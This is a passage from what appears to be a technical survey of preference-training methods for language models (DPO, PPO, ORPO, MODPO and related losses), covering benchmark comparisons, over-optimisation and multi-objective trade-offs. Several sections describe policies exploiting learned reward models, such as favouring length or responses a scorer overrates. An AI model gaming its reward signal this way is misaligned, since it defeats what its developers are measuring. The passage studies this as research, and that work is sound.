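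This is an extreme case. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, the implicit reward is undefined for a response that the reference model never writes, and real language models don't assign any response a probability of exactly zero. The penalty on an unlikely response is therefore large but finite. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some uncovered responses rewards that were too high, but the KL penalty kept PPO from shifting toward them.

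### How much the algorithm matters

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of the algorithm with that of the data. They started every run from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. SFT alone gave an average score of 56.8. They ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, and the average varied by 9.5 points depending on the dataset, from 51.5 (Chatbot Arena votes) to 61.0 (UltraFeedback).

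Changing the algorithm moved it far less. On five datasets with identical pairs for both methods, PPO led DPO by between 0.1 and 1.2 points, and by 0.7 on average. The difference was statistically significant, but it was uneven:

| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
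| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's whole lead in safety comes from one dataset. After training on Chatbot Arena votes, DPO's safety score was 67.3 and PPO's was 79.4, both well below the starting model's 91.8. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind DPO on average. In coding, PPO scored higher on all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions, which might explain some of the gain in reasoning.

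They repeated part of the comparison with Llama 3 8B. PPO scored higher than DPO, by 64.9 to 64.1 with a reward model the same size as the policy and by 65.8 to 64.1 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, although they write in one sentence of their discussion that DPO did better.

PPO's lead over DPO could come from training on responses sampled from the current policy, from a reward model that judges unfamiliar responses better than DPO's implicit reward does, or from extra tuning. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time give some idea of how much each contributes.

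### Training on fresh samples

Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem about which responses a fixed dataset must cover. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the responses of every policy it might consider, while for online reinforcement learning it is enough to cover those of the best policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) is more favourable to DPO, whose loss has less noise than a reward estimated from a single sample and works with responses from any source. However, a lower loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

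Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but samples new pairs from the current policy, so it isolates the effect of fresh samples. A second three-response example from Shi and colleagues shows why they can help. The true rewards are 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C, and $\beta$ is 1. The policy has the same limitation as before and also cannot make A more than about 55 times as likely as B. With a fixed dataset that compares every pair equally often, DPO gives A a probability of only 59%, because comparisons of B with C push the policy towards B. When the pairs come from the current policy, B and C appear together less often as A becomes more likely, so these comparisons have less effect. Online DPO reaches the 55-fold limit, where A has a probability of 87%. A pipeline whose reward model has the same limitation would stop at 59%, like offline DPO.

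Fresh samples don't always fix the problem. When A and B are equally good, as in the earlier example, online DPO stays at the reference model, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to reinforcement learning.

The SafeRLHF results are similarly mixed. Starting from a model fine-tuned on safe responses, ordinary DPO gave 71.8% safe responses. Training on new responses labelled by a reward model raised this to 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three. However, helpfulness fell from −1.62 with ordinary DPO to −3.22 after the first round and then stayed close to −3, far below PPO's. In programming, iterative DPO did worse than SFT, even though the tests labelled its samples almost perfectly. But those samples were much less fresh than PPO's, because Xu and colleagues drew five programs per APPS problem from the base model and used a solution from the dataset when none worked.

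More recently, *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline DPO improved more than online DPO when both used the same external reward model. The online version sampled 16 responses to each prompt. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above its baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding responses that the reward model overrates, and the next round of training reinforces them. In offline DPO, the reward model labels the data only once, so the policy cannot adapt to the reward model's errors.

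That explanation is plausible, but PPO also optimises against a live reward model and did well in the 2024 experiments. Fresh samples seem to help when the labels are reliable, or when the old responses differ greatly from the policy's current outputs, but they can hurt when training lasts long enough for the policy to exploit the scorer.

Developers can also use fresh samples without scoring them. Raheja and Pochhi describe hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to the offline DPO loss and estimates it from the policy's own responses. This penalises the policy for drifting towards responses absent from the data, as in PPO, but without a reward model.

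### Explicit and implicit rewards on new responses

PPO can gain from its own samples only if the reward model scores them sensibly. To compare explicit and implicit rewards, Shi and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 model once as a reward model and once with DPO, on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. Both versions reached at least 85% accuracy on the training pairs. When data were scarce, the reward model did better than the DPO model on labels for both overall quality and safety. Shi and colleagues also cite Razin and others (2026), who found that DPO learned a worse reward with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models too.

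It is less clear how much of this advantage reaches the policy. Ivison and colleagues varied the reward model while keeping PPO's prompts the same. Some reward models learned only from UltraFeedback and others from a larger mixture. They tested each one on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known labels, and by using it to choose the best of 16 responses from the starting model:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
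|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy. The 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved the policy's average score by only 0.6 points over its smaller counterpart, and most of that gain came from school mathematics. PPO beat DPO with all four reward models, even the one that scored just 61.0 on RewardBench. A more accurate reward is therefore unlikely to explain most of PPO's lead on these benchmarks. It can't explain the programming results, because PPO didn't use a reward model for those tasks.

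### Tuning effort

PPO has many more settings than DPO, and the wrong ones can do more harm than the choice of algorithm. Xu and colleagues improved their PPO one step at a time. These are the results on APPS with the 34-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
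| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

An advantage is how much better a response scored than the value model predicted. Normalising rescales the advantages in each batch so that unusually large ones don't dominate the update. A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, which loosens the KL penalty as training goes on.

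Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as SFT. Without the improvements to PPO, iterative DPO would have looked far better, at 34.2%. The improvements mattered much less in dialogue, where they raised PPO's score on HH-RLHF only from 0.706 to 0.718. Basic PPO had already beaten both versions of DPO on that dataset, so the improvements don't explain PPO's lead there.

Weak baselines may also explain earlier results in DPO's favour. The original DPO paper reported that DPO beat PPO, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, based on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs. Even carefully tuned PPO can do worse than DPO. When Ivison and colleagues changed PPO's prompts to include more mathematics and code, the score of their best Llama 3 model fell from 65.8 to 58.9, well below DPO's.

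These experiments support PPO most strongly where the reward is a reliable check and the developer has the resources to tune PPO. On general chat, PPO also had an advantage in 2024, but choosing better data had a larger effect. Most of the evidence comes from older models, and the newer tests are either small or compare only versions of DPO.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation would seem to need a reward model to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in the pipeline with a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They tracked its score while optimising against a second reward model trained on its labels. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve of the form

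$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its data. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for instance, the score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls back to its starting level at 55.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in direct methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops widening the margin once it reaches a fixed target. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak penalty, most models peaked after a quarter of the data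 and got worse for the rest of the epoch. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and little or not at all with 6.9 billion parameters.

The curve from the reward-model experiments fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates peak and then decline than that they follow this particular formula. They also don't show whether direct methods over-optimise more than PPO, since the study trained no PPO models.

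Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy could easily keep one that writes worse summaries. Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, wasn't a reliable sign of a worse model either. If SFT has already trained the reference model on the chosen responses, almost any movement away from it lowers their average probability. Win rates improved during the first part of that fall and declined only later.

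Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses missing from the data, because the loss does not prevent their probabilities from rising. They showed this with a small network that chose among three actions at each step. They trained it on one preferred sequence and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of both sequences in the pair and moved much of that probability to sequences outside the data.

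Length is one feature that direct methods exploit. The implicit reward correlated with summary length much more strongly in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger models. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still declined. Training without a separate reward model therefore still requires stopping early, limiting the KL divergence and testing the model's own outputs.

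### Using both methods in sequence

Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best overall result. DPO needs less compute, but PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labelled responses. PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62% when it used prompts from that benchmark's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not produce a similar gain.

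Developers can combine these methods. Tulu 3, released later in 2024, uses SFT first, then DPO on preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the response, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In that last stage, the reward comes from the program's check instead of a learned reward model. This approach uses DPO for qualities that are easier to compare than to measure, and uses online sampling, which takes more compute, only where the reward is hard to exploit.

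## Several signals with an unchanged pairwise loss

DPO and ORPO take one label per pair of responses, but a developer with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty and safety can still use either loss with little or no change. The simplest way is to merge the ratings into one score and label each pair by that score. The developer can also train on a weighted sum of one loss per objective, or train on one objective after another. These methods settle conflicts between objectives at different points in the process, and they don't always favour the same response.

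### Merging the ratings before labelling

UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many of the experiments described so far, began as a set of separate ratings. Each prompt has four responses from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 for instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. It also gave each response an overall score. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that reward models trained on the aspect ratings were about one percentage point more accurate than those trained on the overall scores. The use of separate aspects may not fully explain this difference, because GPT-4 saw all four responses together when rating aspects but only one at a time when giving overall scores.

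To turn the ratings into pairs, most developers use a binarised version of the dataset. Its makers typically reduce each response to one number, either the overall score or the mean of the four aspects. They then take the top-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three as rejected. Suppose two responses have these ratings:

| | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
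|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |

B becomes the chosen response. The loss receives the same label as it would if one response had scored four 5s and the other four 1s. The label does not reflect how close the two means were, or that A was better on two aspects. Training then makes B more likely relative to A, including in the aspects where A was better.

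Taking the mean is linear scalarisation with a weight of 0.25 for each aspect. If instruction following and helpfulness each had a weight of 0.3 and the other two aspects 0.2, A would win by 4.0 to 3.8. Whoever binarises the data chooses the weights for every later user, who cannot change them without going back to the original ratings. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) uses the same ratings without merging them all. Under one of its definitions, a response is correct if it scores at least 4 for both helpfulness and instruction following. Under another, it needs a 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. A meets only the first definition and B only the second.

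A plain mean would make less sense for HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It would reward verbosity, the amount of detail, as much as correctness, even though more detail isn't always better. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Helpfulness and correctness are therefore nearly the same signal, while verbosity is nearly independent of both. *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced the first version of the dataset, used the same five attributes but reports a correlation of 0.26 between verbosity and helpfulness.

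### Keeping the size of the gap

A small change to the DPO loss can preserve how much better the chosen response was. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\log(s_w-s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\alpha$ sets how much the gap between the scores affects the loss. With $\alpha=0$ the loss is ordinary DPO.

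With $\alpha=1$ and a gap of $g$ between the scores, a pair's weight in the gradient at the start of training is $g/(1+g)$. The weight is 0.2 for A and B above, where the gap is 0.25, and 0.8 for four 5s against four 1s, where the gap is 4. DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5. The logarithm is negative for any gap below 1, so the offset lowers the required margin on doubtful pairs as well as raising it on clear ones.

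This second effect must have been strong in the sentiment experiment that Amini and colleagues ran with GPT-2 Large. They scored negative film reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, which gives an offset of −0.69 or lower, while a positive and a negative review had an offset between 0 and 0.69. Much of the method's effect was therefore to play down pairs with similar scores.

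The first experiment compared DPO with the offset version by training models with many values of $\beta$ and plotting average reward against KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, the offset version accounted for 100%, 66% and 100% of the points on the Pareto front. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic text, DPO made almost no difference with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut toxicity nearly in half. At 10,000 pairs, DPO had almost caught up. On summaries, where people had supplied the scores, the offset version beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts at each temperature, only the 62% result is clearly different from a tie. The benefit seems greatest when pairs are few and the scores come from a classifier. Each experiment used a single quality score, so none tested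 a conflict between objectives.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, reach a similar loss from a different starting point. They add the rating to the reward in the KL-penalised objective and repeat the DPO derivation. The result, rating DPO (RDPO), has an offset proportional to the rating gap instead of its logarithm. A second loss, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true difference in reward:

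$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(g-m)^2}{2V}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the margin, $g$ is the rating gap and $V$ is the variance of the noise, so a smaller $V$ means more trust in the ratings. With $V=1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.60 when the gap is 0.25, and at 4.02 when the gap is 4. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that when each pair has one label, the DPO loss instead keeps falling as the margin grows. The two terms can use different data, so a developer doesn't need both a rating and a label for every pair.

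Ratings help most in theory when rewards differ widely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 5 gives a win rate of 99.3% and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. In a thousand comparisons, the lower-reward response would win about seven times in the first case and two or three times in the second, so it is hard to tell from labels alone which difference is larger. The known guarantee for DPO therefore contains a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential factor and that their methods tolerate some error in the ratings. In their experiments with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO, IPO and SimPO.

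They motivate the methods partly by pointing out that a label doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. But a rating gap doesn't show this either, since it is 1 for ratings of 5 and 4 and also for 2 and 1. If the ratings are merged, a small gap is also ambiguous because the two responses could be nearly identical or, like A and B, have opposite strengths.

### Weighting one loss per objective

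To keep the objectives apart, a developer can label each pair once for each objective, calculate a DPO loss from each label and minimise the weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

This looks like linear scalarisation, but it averages something else. Take two responses, A and B, and let $m$ be the margin by which the policy's implicit reward favours A. Let $p_i$ be the share of comparisons that A wins on objective $i$. The expected loss for objective $i$ is $-p_i\log\sigma(m)-(1-p_i)\log(1-\sigma(m))$. Adding these up with the weights gives

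$$\mathcal{L}=-\bar p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-\bar p)\log(1-\sigma(m)),\qquad \bar p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss for a single objective on which A wins a share $\bar p$ of comparisons. If the policy can set the margin for this pair freely, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=\bar p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p_i=\sigma(d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the difference in reward between A and B on objective $i$. The two approaches therefore aim at different margins:

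$$m_{\text{weighted losses}}=\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\ \text{ with }\ \bar p=\sum_i w_i\,\sigma(d_i),\qquad m_{\text{weighted rewards}}=\sum_i w_i\,d_i$$

Loss weighting averages the preference probabilities, while linear scalarisation averages the rewards. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) use linear scalarisation when they train a policy by reinforcement learning.

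Suppose A's reward is 5 higher than B's on the first objective and 1 lower on the second, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted reward difference is $0.3\times5-0.7\times1=+0.8$, so linear scalarisation favours A with a probability of 0.69. The probabilities of preferring A on each objective separately are 0.993 and 0.269, and their weighted average is 0.486, so loss weighting slightly favours B.

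The preferred response changes because a probability cannot exceed 1. Increasing A's lead on the first objective from 5 to 50 adds only 0.002 to the average, so with these weights no lead on that objective is large enough for A to win. With weighted rewards, A wins if its lead is more than 2.33. The two methods nearly agree when all the differences are small, because the logistic function is almost linear near zero.

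The same effect can work against safety. In the sleeping-tablet example, where the response with the dose led by 2 on helpfulness and trailed by 3 on safety, the two responses tie at a helpfulness weight of 0.6 with weighted rewards and 0.54 with weighted losses. Between those weights, weighted losses favour the response with the dose and weighted rewards favour the pharmacist response, because the logistic function shrinks the large safety difference more than the smaller helpfulness one.

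Averaged probabilities can also form a cycle, even if each objective ranks the responses consistently. Suppose that on the first objective A is better than B by 5 and B is better than C by 5, while on the second A is worse than B by 0.7 and B is worse than C by 0.7. With the same weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A beats B with an average probability of 53%, B beats C with 53%, and C beats A with 56%. The policy therefore can't reach the best margin on all three pairs at once. Weighted rewards avoid the cycle and rank A first, then B, then C.

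With only one label per objective, the sizes of the differences are lost. If the labels conflict, $\bar p$ is the weight of the objective that prefers A. At a weight of 0.3, the best margin is $\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$, however large or small A's advantage was. Both losses are always positive, but their gradients have opposite directions and balance at a finite margin. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, are therefore not quite right to describe the two losses as exact opposites, $\mathcal{L}_1=-\mathcal{L}_2$. With equal weights the margin is zero, so the pair still affects training by holding the policy at the reference model's ratio between the two responses.

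### Training on one objective after another

Developers often receive new preference data after training a model, and repeating the training is expensive. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested how continuing DPO on a second objective affects the first. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained only small add-on matrices, and ran both orders on four datasets. The reference model in the second stage was the policy from the end of the first.

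The datasets represent different relationships between objectives. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs share less than 1% of their prompts. The researchers built the HelpSteer2 pairs from responses whose verbosity or coherence ratings differed by at least one point. PKU-SafeRLHF has a very strong safety signal, since many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. The researchers took instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback, which they expected to be compatible objectives.

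They measured the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favoured the chosen response more strongly than the original model did. An untrained model scores 50% by definition:

| Order of training | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 1 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 38.1% | 57.8% |
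| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 51.2% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 45.3% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 51.4% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 73.5% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
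| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 87.9% |

Training on two objectives in sequence can reduce performance on both. On HH-RLHF, the second stage erased much of what the model had learned in the first. Helpfulness fell the most, by almost 11 points after harmlessness training, with the largest losses on the pairs the model had learned best. Objectives also did worse when trained second. Helpfulness reached 66.1% when trained first but only 57.8% when trained second, partly because harmlessness training had already pushed it below 50%.

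On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed near 96% through later helpfulness training. When helpfulness was trained first, it fell 10 points during harmlessness training, even though the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23. Large gains on some pairs can raise the average while the policy gets worse on many others, so a developer who tracked only the average margin would have missed the forgetting.

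On UltraFeedback, training on either instruction following or honesty also improved the other. Training on instruction following alone gave 84.3% on honesty, slightly more than the 82.4% from training on honesty. Merging the ratings for these two aspects into one label therefore probably loses little. Good responses may tend to have both qualities, or GPT-4 may give similar ratings to different aspects of the same response.

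Bhandari and colleagues also looked for the cause of the forgetting. During the second stage, they compared the direction of each update with the direction that would have improved the first objective, and found the two almost perpendicular in every run, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that the objectives don't directly oppose each other, and suggest that gradual drift or differences in signal strength are more likely causes. But the cosines were just as close to zero on UltraFeedback, where the second stage clearly improved the first objective, so they can't explain much about either the forgetting or the improvement.

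The study scored only fixed responses, so it doesn't show how much less helpful the models' own answers became. Each run used only one random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, training on harmlessness first gave final scores about two points better on both HH-RLHF objectives than training on helpfulness first.

### Generating responses that are better on every objective

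If two labels conflict, each response is worse in some way, and a third response might be better than both. Li and colleagues built a method called SIPO on this idea. They first measured how often labels conflict. In BeaverTails, a set of responses to safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in 54% of pairs. In the first HelpSteer dataset, at least two labels disagreed in 12% of pairs when three attributes were compared, and in 18% when all five were.

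To test the effect of conflicting pairs, the experiments used equally large datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They covered multi-objective DPO and DPO soups, a method that trains a separate model for each objective and then averages the models' weights. Both methods did worse as the share of conflicting pairs grew. At 90%, DPO soups performed almost no better than the SFT model. This is plausible, since training on nearly opposite labels should move the models' weights in opposite directions, and averaging them would cancel most of the change. But removing the conflicting pairs narrowed the range of trade-offs that the models could reach.

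SIPO replaces these pairs instead:

1. Train one DPO model for each objective on the original labels.
2. Generate new responses by mixing the models' next-token predictions with several different weights.
3. Have the mixed models write a review of each response and revise it.
4. Keep a revised response only if the models' implicit rewards rank it above both originals on every objective, and on several weighted mixtures.
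5. Continue DPO with the new response as chosen and each original in turn as rejected, plus an SFT term.

In the last step, the label is the same for every objective, so the pairwise loss has no conflict to resolve.

With Llama 2 7B, SIPO produced a better Pareto front than multi-objective DPO, DPO soups and loss weighting on both HelpSteer and BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, it raised the helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 on average. Skipping the filter in step 4 hurt performance more than skipping the revision. On pairs without conflicts, SIPO did not improve results and sometimes did worse than mixing the original models' predictions without further training.

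The new responses didn't always achieve the method's aim. On BeaverTails, separate reward models scored them as much more harmless than the originals, but 0.4 points less helpful on average than the originals labelled as more helpful. The filter relies on the DPO models' implicit rewards, so it can let through responses that only appear better on every objective. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored higher for correctness and verbosity, but a higher verbosity score only means that an answer is longer and more detailed. The evaluation used only reward models, so we don't know whether people would prefer the results.

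### Conflicting labels under ORPO

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO with merged labels by training it on binarised UltraFeedback. They also trained it on HH-RLHF, but they reported only one win rate for each comparison, which doesn't show how well ORPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments on offsets, sequential training and SIPO used DPO, and the rating-aware losses extend DPO and IPO.

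The results may not carry over to ORPO, because its SFT term treats a conflict differently. Suppose a developer calculates an ORPO loss for each objective, and the two objectives prefer different responses. With equal weights and equal average token probabilities, the two odds-ratio terms cancel, but the SFT terms don't, since each raises the probability of the response its objective prefers. DPO would hold the ratio between the two responses' probabilities in place, whereas ORPO would train the model to imitate both responses. That may be harmless if one answer is brief and the other detailed. In the sleeping-tablet example, however, ORPO would train the model to imitate the answer that gives the dose, even though the safety label marked it as worse.

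## Multi-objective DPO: other objectives as a margin in the loss

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed multi-objective DPO (MODPO) as a substitute for reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards (MORLHF). MODPO aims at the same weighted sum but trains with a pairwise loss. Weighting one DPO loss per objective would average preference probabilities instead of rewards. In MODPO, the policy learns from the preference pairs of one objective, and the loss subtracts a margin that represents the other objectives.

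### From a weighted reward to a loss

Take two objectives. The dataset has preference pairs for the first, with an unknown reward $r_1$, while a model or a rule can calculate the second reward, $r_2$. The developer gives them weights of $w$ and $1-w$. The optimal policy for the weighted sum, $\pi_w$, follows the same formula as in DPO:

$$w\,r_1(x,y)+(1-w)\,r_2(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_w(x)$$

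Solving for the reward behind the labels gives

$$r_1(x,y)=\frac{1}{w}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-(1-w)\,r_2(x,y)+\beta\log Z_w(x)\right]$$

As in DPO, the term with $Z_w(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry probability, and putting the policy in training in the place of $\pi_w$ gives the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\,G-(1-w)\,d_2}{w}\right)$$

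Here $G$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, and $d_2=r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)$ is the difference between the two responses' scores on the second objective. With $w=1$ this is ordinary DPO. With more than two objectives, a weighted sum of the differences on the other objectives replaces $(1-w)\,d_2$. Zhou and colleagues' code for the loss is two lines longer than the code for DPO.

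If the true difference on the labelled objective is $d_1$, the average loss over many labels is lowest when

$$\beta\,G=w\,d_1+(1-w)\,d_2$$

This is the target of linear scalarisation. The result depends on DPO's assumptions, including an unrestricted policy and enough preference pairs, and also requires $r_2$ to be accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, the weights are equal, and the second objective favours the chosen response by 2. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(0.2\,G-2)$. Before training, $G$ is 0 and the loss is 2.13, compared with 0.69 for DPO. The second objective alone accounts for a weighted reward difference of $0.5\times2=1$, which the difference in implicit rewards matches when $G=10$. At that gap, the implied difference on the labelled objective is 0, and a larger gap implies that the chosen response is better on that objective. If 73% of labellers prefer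 the chosen response, so that $d_1=1$, a gap of 15 minimises the expected loss.

If the second objective instead counts against the chosen response by 2, the even point is −10 and the best gap is −5. The policy should then become less likely to write the chosen response, relative to the other one. No single label can produce this result, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $G$ is always negative. Each training step on a pair therefore favours its chosen response, and $d_2$ affects only the size of the step.

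The reversal requires labels that disagree. In the sleeping-tablet example, the response with the dose scores 2 higher on helpfulness and 3 lower on safety than the referral to a pharmacist. Suppose the labels are for helpfulness and the two objectives are weighted equally. Out of 100 labellers, about 88 choose the dose and 12 choose the referral. At the start of training, each label for the dose has a weight of 0.05 in the gradient, and each label for the referral has 0.95. The 12 labels therefore contribute more to the gradient in total than the 88, by about 11 to 4, and the policy moves towards the referral.

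With one label per pair, the dataset probably records only a preference for the dose, so this pair pushes the policy slightly in the wrong direction. The policy has to learn caution from other, similar pairs. DPO also has trouble with labels that never disagree, but in MODPO these labels can affect both which response is preferred and how far the policy moves.

### When the labelled objective has little weight

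As $w$ approaches zero, the best implicit reward difference approaches $d_2$, so the labels stop mattering. This is the right target, but dividing by $w$ makes it harder to train towards. These are the values for $\beta=0.1$ and $d_2=2$:

| $w$ | Gap at which the pair counts as even | Loss before training | Factor $\beta/w$ in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
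| 0.01 | 19.8 | 198 | 10 |

When $w$ is very small, a pair affects the policy at full strength until its gap reaches the even point, and then has almost no effect. If the second objective scores the rejected response higher, the untrained policy is already past that point, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. The loss is undefined at $w=0$.

Developers can avoid the problem by training directly on the second objective when it has all the weight. They can also swap the roles of the two objectives if both have preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues tried harmlessness and helpfulness in each role, and neither choice was consistently better.

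### Rewards the method still needs

MODPO removes reinforcement learning but still needs some reward models, because the developer needs a score on each additional objective for both responses in every pair. In their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues first trained a language model with DPO on harmlessness pairs and used its implicit reward as $r_2$. This model also served as the finished policy for $w=0$. In their other experiment, they reused public reward models. The responses don't change during training, so a developer can calculate the scores once and store them. *AMoPO* (2025), which proposes a method without reward or reference models, lists the number of models MODPO requires as a drawback.

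The scores also need comparable scales. A reward fitted to preference pairs is measured in log-odds, but a rule that awards +1 or −1 is not. If the two weights are equal, doubling the safety score has the same effect as changing the safety weight to two thirds and the other weight to one third, and lowering $\beta$ by a third. The weights alone therefore do not show how much a policy favours safety.

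If no objective has preference pairs, Zhou and colleagues label pairs at random and put the whole weighted reward in the subtracted term, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta G-d)$, where $d$ is the difference in that reward between the two responses. Each response is equally likely to be labelled as preferred, so the average loss is lowest when $\beta G=d$. This version needs a score for every objective.

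### Experiments on safety and long answers

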